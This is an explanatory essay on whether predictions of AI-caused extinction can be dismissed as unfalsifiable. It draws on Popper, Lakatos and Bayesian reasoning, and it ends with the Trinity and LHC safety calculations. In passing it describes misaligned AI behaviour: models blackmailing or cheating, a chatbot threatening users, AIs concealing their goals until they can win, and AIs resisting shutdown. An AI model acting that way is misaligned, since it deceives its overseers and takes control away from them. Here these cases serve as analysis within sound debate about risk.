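# Predictions of AI catastrophe that cannot be tested in advance, and whether they can be dismissed as unfalsifiable

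## The objection and what it is aimed at

Predictions of AI catastrophe are claims that advanced artificial intelligence will, or could, kill everyone or permanently end human control over humanity's future. Some people who build AI systems make such predictions, as do people who want that work to stop. A common objection is that nobody can test these predictions before the event, and that untestable claims have no place in science or lawmaking. Philosophers call a claim falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, so that observation would count against it. In these terms, the objection is that the predictions are unfalsifiable.

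The best-known short version of the objection is in *Why AI Will Save the World*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He called the view that AI will kill humanity "non-scientific" and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that a danger zone was close. He said almost the only answer he heard was that he could not prove the catastrophe won't happen.

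The same essay contains two other arguments that are easily mistaken for this one. Andreessen holds that the fear is a category error, since AI is code that people own and control and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. If he is right, the prediction is confused and needs no test. He also likens the people who believe it to an apocalypse cult, a comparison that Recht (2026) was still making in *The Doom Franchise* in November 2026. That argument is about the believers and leaves open whether a test exists. Andreessen also has a financial interest in the answer. TIME reported that his fund backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. This is a reason to read him warily, but not to dismiss his questions.

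Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who also work in the AI industry, later made a longer version of the objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They criticize a single book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most prominent advocates of the view that building superhuman AI would end in extinction. Barnett and his co-authors ask for predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, and concede that it would be unreasonable to ask for a demonstration with a live, unfriendly one. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI.

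### What the prediction says

The claim under attack has several parts, and a critic may accept some of them while rejecting others. In plain steps:

1. People build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. The AI is misaligned, which is to say that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.
3. It can resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.
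4. Humanity suffers an existential catastrophe: extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which it never recovers.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the argument for catastrophe to two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. The paper describes four main ways the argument could fail. The science might prove too hard. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful AI might have goals that give it no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason. The philosophers also doubt that superintelligence is necessary for catastrophe, since millions of AIs of roughly human ability might be dangerous enough if they were in charge of much of the economy and of weapons.

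People who define the last step differently could see the same future and disagree about whether the prediction had come true. Cappelen and his colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as catastrophes, but they exclude a world in which AI holds political control and still lets humans run their private lives. Under the wider definition in step 4, that world is a catastrophe if the loss of control is permanent.

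Each step also needs its own evidence, because support for one part of a pathway does not automatically carry over to the rest, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. An AI model cheating on a programming task is some evidence about step 2, but very little evidence about whether such a system could defeat a determined effort to shut it down, and even less about whether every human population would then fail to survive or recover.

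Whether an outcome could refute the claim also depends on how strongly someone holds it. According to Barnett and colleagues' summary, Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that AI trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of acting on them. A single superintelligence built that way that left humanity alive and permanently in charge would refute this. Many other people give only a probability, such as 10 percent, which no single outcome can refute.

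AI has advanced a great deal since Andreessen wrote. By late 2026 the leading systems write software, work through long tasks with little supervision and help with the research that produces their successors. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that in November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that an AI able to match the staff of an AI laboratory would probably arrive in 2027. Wennerberg also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who put the chance that misaligned AI will disrupt or end ordinary life within a year at "maybe 20%", and Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. If these people are anywhere near right, there is little time to settle what would count as evidence.

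The two sides mostly agree about what present systems can do. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a set of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a long-running technology podcast, and checked a sample of the results against human coders. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral. Opposing speakers disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether humanity could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts. Still, one would expect a disagreement about forecasts to lead to arguments about testability, because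 neither side can point to the outcome it predicts.

### Three complaints under one word

People who call the prediction unfalsifiable may mean any of three things, and a good answer to one can leave the others untouched.

Critics who call a prediction of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable may mean that no observation could count against it. Hickey's *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this charge against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Hickey says Bostrom describes so many separate ways to reach extinction that a critic who rules out one is always met with another, and no amount of contrary evidence is enough. Barnett and colleagues make the same charge against Yudkowsky and Soares, on different grounds. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of bad behaviour by existing models, including blackmail and cheating, and say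 these look just like what their theory predicts. When models behave well, they reply that developers trained the models to seem friendly, so the friendliness reveals little about what the models would do with more power. A critic can fairly ask what behaviour would count against the theory.

Several people who replied to Hickey rejected the charge. One pointed out that a list of scenarios is finite, so a critic can work through it and weigh the evidence against each. Another, Richard Kennaway, noted that an aeroplane can also fail in many ways and that fixing one defect leaves the rest. He asked whether that makes safety engineering unfalsifiable.

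A different complaint is that, although the claim rules out some possible observation, nobody can safely check for it. A superintelligence that had every opportunity to kill us and never did would refute the claim, but somebody would have to build it to find out. Hickey contrasts this with nuclear weapons. A government can explode one bomb in a desert, measure the effects and infer what hundreds would do to cities, but nobody can build a superintelligence first and then safely test its destructive powers. The prediction is therefore untestable in advance, meaning that it is falsifiable in principle but nobody can safely run a decisive test before the event, although weaker tests may still be available.

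Yudkowsky and Soares agree with this complaint and consider it central to the danger. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they divide AI development into an earlier period, when the AI is too weak to kill everyone, and a later one, when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only in the earlier period, but the ideas must work in the later one "on the first try". Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think the Missing test is a result of the situation their theory describes, although the critic sees it as a defect in the theory. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the division is so sharp, and expect AI to pass through intermediate stages in which people can notice and fix problems.

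The remaining complaint is that if the prediction comes true, nobody will be left to confirm it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against putting numbers on AI extinction, considers someone who puts the risk at 30 percent. If AI goes well, this person can point to the other 70 percent, and if it goes badly, the 30 percent is vindicated, provided "anyone is still alive to update their priors". Strictly, this complaint is about confirmation and has little to do with falsification, because people would be alive to see the prediction fail. It also doesn't apply to some versions of the prediction. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a permanent loss of human influence that is compatible with survival and even material prosperity. People in that world would be around to notice the loss, though they might argue for a long time about whether it was permanent.

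Andreessen's questions touch on more than one of these. He asks what would falsify the hypothesis, which a defender can answer by naming an observation that the claim rules out. He also asks how we would know that we were getting into a danger zone, which calls for a signal that arrives early. A defender may have a good answer to the first question and none to the second.

### Base rates, priors and the weight of evidence

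Most of the argument about these complaints uses a few terms from probability. The simplest way to estimate the probability of an event is to count how often it has happened before. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute uses this as an example of an accountable probability. Anyone who doubted Graunt could redo the sums from the registers. Children born in London are the reference class here, the set of past cases with which one compares a new case. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set, which here is 36 in 100.

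No such register exists for AI catastrophe, and it isn't obvious which past cases would belong in one. Cosmos Institute lists three candidates: new technologies going wrong, catastrophes that strike a whole species, and unprecedented transitions in the nature of intelligence. Each suggests a different base rate (the last has no past cases to count), and Cosmos Institute argues that there is no principle for choosing the right one. Published estimates run from 0 to 99 percent, perhaps partly because people start from different comparisons.

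However someone arrives at a starting figure, there is a rule for changing it. The probability given to a claim before taking in a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them, and is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

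Suppose a person gives the catastrophe claim a prior of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. She then learns something three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds become 3 to 19, so her posterior is 3/22, or about 14 percent. If the evidence had been equally likely either way, she would have stayed at 5 percent, however striking it looked.

Under the rule, if an observation would raise her confidence in a claim, its failure to appear must lower her confidence by some amount, so evidence cannot count in one direction only. If the evidence had a 60 percent chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false, which gives the ratio of three, then it had a 40 percent chance of not turning up if the claim is true and an 80 percent chance if it is false. If she looks and finds nothing, the ratio is one half, and her 5 percent should fall to about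 2.6. In these terms, a claim forbids nothing if every possible observation has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Claims that come as probabilities fit the same scheme. Suppose one theory of AI gives a 20 percent chance of severe disruption within a year, a rival theory gives 1 percent, and someone finds the two equally credible. A quiet year was 80 percent likely on the first theory and 99 percent likely on the rival, so it lowers his confidence in the first from 50 percent to about 45. A year of severe disruption would raise it to about 95. The quiet year doesn't refute the first theory, but it is some evidence against it, and a run of quiet years would be stronger evidence if the theory kept giving the same 20 percent chance each year.

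Bayes' rule cannot raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Cosmos Institute reports that Andreessen puts the chance of AI doom at 0 percent and Yudkowsky puts it at roughly 95 to 100 percent. No observation could change the mind of someone who meant 0 or 100 literally.

The two sides disagree about a likelihood ratio, which is how probable friendly chatbots are if the theory is true, divided by how probable they are if it is false. Yudkowsky and Soares think the ratio is close to 1, because a model repeatedly trained to sound helpful would sound helpful whatever its aims were. Barnett and colleagues think that if the theory were true, people would by now have caught AI systems plotting against them far more often than they have, given millions of daily conversations and many situations that never appeared in training. On their view the ratio is well below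 1, and each uneventful day counts a little against the prediction.

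## Whether an unfalsifiable claim may be dismissed

Andreessen's question about what would falsify the hypothesis goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, where his friends admired the theories of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler and saw confirmation of them everywhere. He once described to Adler a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler easily explained it without ever having seen the child. Popper came to think that Freud's and Adler's theories could account equally well for a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one, and that this was a weakness. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly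 out of place. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and finding no shift would have refuted the theory.

Popper wanted his test to tell science from pseudo-science. He wrote that his problem was neither "When is a theory true?" nor "When is a theory acceptable?" He knew that science often errs, and thought that pseudo-science "may happen to stumble on the truth". He believed that Freud and Adler had seen some important things correctly, and that their ideas might one day find a place in a testable psychology. So if a prediction of AI catastrophe fails Popper's test, it is not a scientific theory as it stands. Andreessen's word "non-scientific" could then be accurate, but the prediction could still come true.

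### The wording decides what could refute it

Sentences that sound alike can differ in whether they are falsifiable, which is Popper's criterion for science. A single white raven would prove "There are white ravens" and refute "All ravens are black." But no search can disprove the first claim, because there might be a white raven where nobody has looked, and no number of black ravens can prove the second. Popper thought that laws of nature were "all" statements, since the conservation of energy, for instance, implies that there is no perpetual motion machine. He put "there is" statements on their own outside science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he rejected the rival view that a claim is meaningful if someone could in principle verify it, partly because it would count statements like "unicorns exist" as scientific.

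In a passage reposted on a philosophy forum as *Karl Popper summoning demons*, Popper considers the theory that some sequence of Latin couplets would make the Devil appear if pronounced in the right way at the right time and place. One success would prove this theory, but no number of failures could disprove it, because the right couplets might be ones that nobody has tried.

"AI will some day destroy us" has the same form. It is a claim that the catastrophe will happen on some unspecified date, so human survival to 2050 or 2500 would not refute it. It can still become less probable. Suppose someone gives it a probability of 50 percent, spread evenly over the next 50 years at one percentage point per year. After 20 years without a catastrophe, 20 of those points have been ruled out. The remaining 30 stand against 50 for no catastrophe, so her probability should now be 30/80, or 37.5 percent.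 She can avoid the drop only by refusing to say anything about dates or by moving them back as each one passes, and critics are entitled to watch for both.

"AI will destroy us by 2035" does much better on Popper's test than "AI will destroy us some day", because it will be false if humanity is still alive and in charge in 2036. But the dated claim cannot be more probable than the undated one, since if AI destroys us by 2035, it destroys us some day. It is less probable if there is any chance of a later catastrophe. Popper recognized that the more a theory rules out, the more ways it has of being wrong. He considered that a merit because he was looking for theories worth testing. Someone deciding whether to worry about AI wants to know how probable a catastrophe is, and adding a date can only make the prediction less probable. Survival past 2035 would also refute only the claim with that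 date, not a prediction of catastrophe by 2045.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book amounts to a third version, that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. This claim rules out any superintelligence that humanity survives, much as physics rules out any perpetual motion machine, so a single exception would refute it. But it doesn't specify how soon everyone dies. If a superintelligence might wait before acting, ten peaceful years after somebody built one would not refute the claim, and perhaps fifty wouldn't either. Before anyone could hold its defenders to it, the claim would need a time limit and an agreed way to tell a superintelligence from a system that falls just short.

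The hopeful claim does worse by this standard. "There is a safe way to build superintelligence" is a "there is" statement, so one success would prove it but no number of failures could refute it. A strict follower of Popper would have to class the optimists' claim as unfalsifiable, like the one about the Latin couplets, and Yudkowsky and Soares's as falsifiable, like the conservation of energy. Hardly anyone would treat that as a reason to believe in doom, so most of the argument is evidently not about the prediction's logical form.

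### A claim that only the end would confirm

Philosophers of religion have debated part of this question. In the mid-twentieth century, Antony Flew argued that believers keep qualifying their claims about God until no event could count against them. John Hick replied in 1960 with a story about two men travelling a road. One believes it leads to a Celestial City and the other believes it leads nowhere. Nothing on the journey settles the question, but when they turn the last corner, one of them will prove to have been right. Hick called this eschatological verification. He argued that a claim about life after death has real content because people could confirm it after they die.

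Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's method theology, which makes the comparison with Hick natural, but extinction by AI is nearly the reverse of Hick's case. Hick's believer finds out if he is right, but if he is wrong nobody ever does, because nobody is there to notice that there is no afterlife. People who wrongly predict extinction can find out that they were wrong, provided that they set a time limit. Their prediction therefore does better by Popper's standard, which requires that a claim could be shown to be false.

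Hick's travellers also have no other road to take, and nothing they do changes what is round the corner. People, however, can decide not to build superintelligence. The claim that building it would kill everyone would then never be tested, and those who believe it would be content with that.

### Fitting the theory to whatever happens

Critics have a better case when they look at how people have defended the theory over time. Popper conceded that nobody can tell from a theory's wording alone whether it is falsifiable, because a determined defender can save any theory by adding assumptions, redefining terms or doubting the observer. He therefore looked at what a theory's supporters do when evidence contradicts it. In his account, some of Marx's early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and turned out false, and Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence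 to make them agree. Popper called this a conventionalist stratagem. Percival, in *Karl Popper on the Web*, discusses the later term, immunizing stratagem, for a change to a theory that makes it less testable. Astrologers, according to Popper, instead made predictions so vague that they could hardly fail.

In 2024 Barnett made this kind of charge against MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI had just announced that it would try to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Barnett noted that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80 percent unless the world paused AI development. He argued that anyone whose model of reality could support such a sweeping claim should be able to use it to make novel predictions about the period before the catastrophe. As far as he knew, in some twenty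 years MIRI had made no major prediction of that kind that came true.

In a 2025 essay, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also object that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither the rise of language models nor how easy it would be to make capable ones behave in a friendly way, but then maintained that their theories had been compatible with both all along. Barnett and his colleagues argue that, whether the two men reinterpreted their earlier claims or those claims were always vague enough to fit anything, the result is a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact".

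The difference matters more than Barnett and colleagues allow. Someone can reinterpret a failed prediction only if the theory made one, and in that case the theory was falsifiable and the evidence went against it. Barnett and colleagues also count the shortage of AIs caught plotting as evidence against the theory, but a theory that predicts plotting is not compatible with every observation. The two complaints are consistent only if Yudkowsky and Soares began with a theory that predicted visible plotting in systems like today's and changed it when little appeared. To show that, a critic needs a dated text containing the original prediction.

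The best-known attempt to find a failed prediction concerns human values. For years MIRI's writers stressed that human values are complex and would be hard to specify for a machine. Chatbots now give sensible answers when asked whether an outcome would be good or bad. Critics say this shows that MIRI's prediction failed. Defenders answer that they never doubted a clever machine could learn what people value, and that the hard part was always getting it to care. The old texts give some support to both readings, which suggests they should have been clearer. The case is therefore weaker than Popper's against Marxism, where the failed prediction was plainly stated.

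Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, pointed out that scientists routinely keep a theory despite contrary observations, and are often right to. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path Newton's theory predicted. Some of them kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

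Le Verrier proposed both of his planets to save the same theory. Lakatos therefore judged a whole line of research by what its repairs led to. He called a research programme progressive if its repairs led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if they only accommodated facts that were already known.

Yudkowsky and Soares's repair, the argument that trained friendliness reveals little, does lead to some predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) sketches five stages of AI development. In the first, AIs are too simple to consider harming anyone. In the second, they talk openly about crude plans until their makers train the talk away. In the third, they have more coherent goals, which training might still remove. In the fourth, they are clever enough to hide their goals, and in the fifth, they expect to win, and they act. The early stages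 don't count as predictions, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had already threatened users by the time Yudkowsky wrote, and he cites it. The fourth stage does commit him to the prediction that capable models will come to have aims that they conceal.

From the outside, however, a model in the fourth stage looks just like one whose training worked, so researchers would need ways to detect concealed aims. If they had good methods, applied them to very capable models and found nothing, a defender who replied that the aims must be hidden deeper would be in Le Verrier's position with Vulcan. By Lakatos's standard, it is too early to call the programme degenerating, but its defenders will have to make some new predictions that are confirmed, as Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune was.

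### If the claim is untestable, so is its denial

One reply to critics who call these predictions unfalsifiable is that the critics' own view is equally hard to test in the short term. In the comments on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the user 1a3orn asked people worried about AI to make surprising, falsifiable predictions "apart from 'we're all going to die.'" A defender answered that when two groups have made the same short-term predictions, neither can call the other's view unfalsifiable, because the claim that AI will not kill us implies no more about the short term than the claim that it will.

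The defender illustrated this with a dog in a burning room. One person predicts that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and brighter, and the dog will burn to death. Compared with someone who expects the fire to go out, this person makes falsifiable predictions, and they come true one after another. But compared with someone who agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive, this person predicts nothing different until the end. On this view, a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival, and the rival is equally falsifiable relative to it.

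By Popper's standard, the prediction and its denial are not equally unfalsifiable. No period of survival can falsify "AI will some day destroy us", but a single catastrophe can falsify "AI will never destroy us". Someone who defends the prediction by treating the two alike still has a point about probability. If a quiet year is exactly as likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, it doesn't change the probability of either claim. A critic who says that no evidence available today bears on the prediction therefore cannot use today's evidence against it, and must defend a low prior probability on other grounds.

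A prediction of catastrophe is no harder to test than its denial, but that doesn't make the catastrophe more likely. 1a3orn responded that we would ask someone who predicted an asteroid strike where in the sky to look for the asteroid, and would expect someone who predicted a supernatural doom to perform a miracle before we acted on the warning. The denial of a supernatural doom is no easier to test than the prophecy, and most people are still right to disbelieve the prophecy.

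The defender thought the main question was whether AI resembles the fire or the supernatural. That seems right, but the burning-room analogy depends on our knowing from many other fires what happens to animals that stay in burning rooms, and we have no such experience of what a superintelligence does to people.

The defender also argued that the worried side had made predictions. A decade or so earlier, it had said that human-level AI would arrive within our lifetimes, that interest in AI would probably not collapse again, that developers would build unified agents instead of collections of separate tools, and that companies and countries would race and sacrifice safety. These predictions have held up well. Another commenter objected that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted much of this in the 1990s, before MIRI existed. 1a3orn added that such forecasts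 were not specific to MIRI's theory, and that MIRI's distinctive emphasis on clever algorithms over sheer computing power looked mistaken. The defender disputed this, crediting algorithms with about half of recent progress. Either way, the successful forecasts mostly concern how capable AI would become, so someone who expected AI to turn out well could also have made them.

MIRI's supporters explain the lack of more distinctive forecasts by arguing that it can be easier to predict where a process ends than how it gets there. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have done so within the hour. A novice playing chess against a strong program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Barnett accepted that such cases exist and asked what made AI one of them. Physicists know about the atom because they have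 measured many others like it, and chess programs have a long record of beating people. Astronomers tracking an asteroid, or epidemiologists early in an epidemic, can usually predict something about the middle as well as the end. It is quite possible that only the endpoint of an AI catastrophe is predictable, but anyone who says so still needs some reason for confidence about that endpoint, and the analogies don't provide one.

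### What vagueness costs

A further objection to the symmetry argument is that the two sides may not run the same risk of being proved wrong. Suppose one forecaster predicts rain tomorrow, another predicts dry weather, and a third has a theory that fits either. Tomorrow's weather will prove one of the first two wrong, but it cannot count against the third. Similarly, suppose that models that plot against their users would count against the optimists' view of AI, while pessimists say that their own theory fits plotting and friendliness equally well. Then only the optimists have taken a risk, and they deserve some credit if their prediction holds.

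Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the evidence counts against the pessimists. Suppose that models of today's ability had a 95 percent chance of being mostly friendly in ordinary use under the optimists' theory, and a 50 percent chance under the pessimists' theory, which is compatible with anything. The observed friendliness then has a likelihood ratio of 50/95, or about 0.53, against the pessimists. Someone who started out finding the two theories equally credible should now give the pessimists' theory a probability of about 34 percent, which is a real drop but far from a refutation. Ten independent observations of the same strength would bring it below 0.2 percent, but independent observations are hard to get, because a million conversations with a single model are in large part the same observation repeated.

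This calculation is unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares in one way. Since they expect training to make nearly any model sound friendly, they too can claim to have given friendliness a probability of about 95 percent, so observing it doesn't count against their theory. They might also say that their theory predicts precisely the mixture people see, in which models are mostly helpful but occasionally behave very oddly. That would be a good answer if they had written down the prediction before the odd behaviour appeared and said roughly how common it would be. Optimists who concluded that AI is easy to make friendly only after using a friendly chatbot have also fitted a theory to the data.

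When someone doesn't know what will happen, a spread of probabilities is the right forecast, even if it is hard to refute. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, one character thinks that a coin is fair and another that it always lands heads. If the coin is fair, the next toss has a 50 percent chance of refuting the second theory, while no single toss could refute the first. That is no reason to assume that a coin found on the street is biased. If one coin in 10,000 has two heads, a toss that lands heads raises the chance that this is one of them from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000. The always-heads theory has then passed its test but is still almost certainly false.

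Most of the dialogue is about a financier whose investors have each received 144 percent of their money if they asked for it back after two years. His spokesperson tells the public to trust this record and not theories about hidden motives. The other main character, an epistemologist, replies that a fraudster would also pay the early investors, to attract more. When the epistemologist admits to not knowing whether the scheme will fail within two years, the spokesperson calls the suspicion of fraud unfalsifiable. A reader later looked for someone making the spokesperson's argument about AI and found no one.

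Barnett and colleagues come nearest to it, though their example supports the opposite conclusion. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. Both explanations are consistent with bringing the cookies, but it would be absurd to take the second seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

In both the cookie and investment examples, somebody behaves well, and a sinister theory explains the good behaviour as easily as an innocent one. We trust the coworker because hardly anyone poisons an office. We suspect the financier because, as Yudkowsky's epistemologist remarks, reliable returns of 20 percent a year are extremely hard to earn honestly. Falsifiability doesn't help in either case. Our judgement depends on how common each kind of person is, which we know from many other coworkers and financiers. So the question for AI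 is whether current training methods usually produce systems that share our aims or systems that only appear to. The two sides answer with different analogies, and although it may be hard to settle which is better, that argument is at least about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which gave humans tastes that nobody could have foreseen, such as a liking for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that selection acts only through a small genome, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly, which makes it more like raising a child who absorbs the values of the surrounding culture.

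### What the charge can establish

If a critic shows that a theory of AI catastrophe is compatible with anything AI systems might do before superintelligence, then its supporters have specified it poorly, and the behavior of present systems gives no reason for confidence in it. The critic can also argue for a low prior, for instance from the record of earlier technologies, as Barnett did. Neither argument makes the theory false. Barnett put the chance of extinction from AI this century at less than 20 percent in the same comment where he said MIRI's theories appeared unfalsifiable. His estimate is far below MIRI's but well above Andreessen's estimate of zero.

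The charge also depends on what a particular person has written, so it does not cover everyone who expects a catastrophe. In the discussion after Barnett's comment, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, and put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad above 50 percent. Barnett said he would not call those views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had published detailed predictions for the next several years.

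The charge of unfalsifiability is strongest against very high confidence. To move from 10 percent to 99 percent, a person needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 891, since odds of 1 to 9 have to become 99 to 1. If observations supplied that evidence, different observations would have lowered the probability, and the believer should be able to say what those would have been. Otherwise the confidence must have come from reasoning. That is legitimate, since mathematicians often learn things without new observations, but they have to show each step so that others can look for mistakes.

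## What calculation can settle before the event

Physicists have at least twice had to decide whether an experiment might destroy the world when the only decisive test was to run it. In the 1940s, some of them feared that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. In the 2000s, critics of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, feared that it would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. In both cases, calculation produced strong evidence that the feared disaster would not happen.

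### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere in 1942, at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the main worry was nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. At a high enough temperature, nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. If a bomb started this reaction, the energy might heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, and the reaction would spread. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that the chance was very low. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to consult the physicist Arthur Compton, who later recalled that they had wanted further experiments to make sure. When the first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

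Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a classified report the following year. Fusion heats the air because fragments of each reaction collide with other nuclei. But the collisions also heat electrons, which then give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes without heating the air nearby. They compared the two rates, because the fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

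Since they had no measurements, the three physicists chose assumptions that favoured disaster. They estimated reaction rates from the full geometrical size of the nuclei and assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic one likely to matter. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, their "safety factor", shrank as the air got hotter. This disquieted them, but they calculated that no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such temperatures. They concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work highly desirable.

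That work didn't require anyone to risk igniting the atmosphere, because the calculation had shown that the danger depended partly on how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, which could be measured safely. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee used a new accelerator to measure that rate. According to Wiescher and Langanke, it was lower than Teller and his co-authors had assumed, so their estimate had overstated the danger.

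According to a popular story, the risk was three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the figure to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. When Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the number in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* instead gives the figure as one in three million, about a ninth as large.

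Bethe is the better guide to the physics. A comparison of energy gains and losses doesn't yield a figure like three in a million, and Buck's article doesn't explain where that figure came from. But Bethe (1946) had taken the question seriously, calling the public's concern "very well taken" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and saying that it needed examining in great detail. And if "impossible" means that ignition would break the laws of physics as he understood them, we still have to ask how likely he was to have made a mistake.

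### Black holes at the collider

CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, had to change its argument for safety more than once. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, recounts how physicists had defended an earlier American collider, RHIC, by arguing that it lacked the power to make black holes. Around 2001, Steven Giddings and other theorists suggested that if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. A CERN panel accepted this in 2003 but replied that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. Nobody had observed this evaporation. In 2004 the physicists William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold wrote that whether real black holes evaporate "remains an open question". Unruh thought it would take very weird physics to stop them from evaporating, but CERN now needed an argument that would hold even if Hawking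 was wrong.

Cosmic rays are fast particles that constantly strike the Earth from space. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² of them with at least the energy of a Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collision have hit the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the collider's two main detectors over its planned life. The equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes has therefore already taken place on Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, without destroying either. This argument needs hardly any theory about what the collisions produce.

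The cosmic-ray argument has a gap, which Ellis and colleagues acknowledged. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it makes keeps moving at high speed and might pass through the Earth. At the LHC two beams meet head-on, and some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth in either case, because charged objects lose energy as they pass through matter. A fast neutral one might not stop, in which case the Earth's survival would not be evidence that slow ones are safe.

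Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this case by supposing that the reassuring theory was false. They calculated how fast black holes would grow if they never evaporated and stayed electrically neutral. The growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity, made stronger by the extra dimensions, returns to its ordinary strength. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to do much before the Sun died. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even neutral black holes, but astronomers can see white dwarfs that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no value of the distance leaves the Earth in danger. Where they were unsure,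 Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist who opposed running the collider, calculated that a black hole it produced might take slightly more than five years to become a threat. Other physicists rejected his argument as invalid, but anyone who accepted it could not have concluded from surviving the first day that the collider was safe.

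### When the argument itself may be wrong

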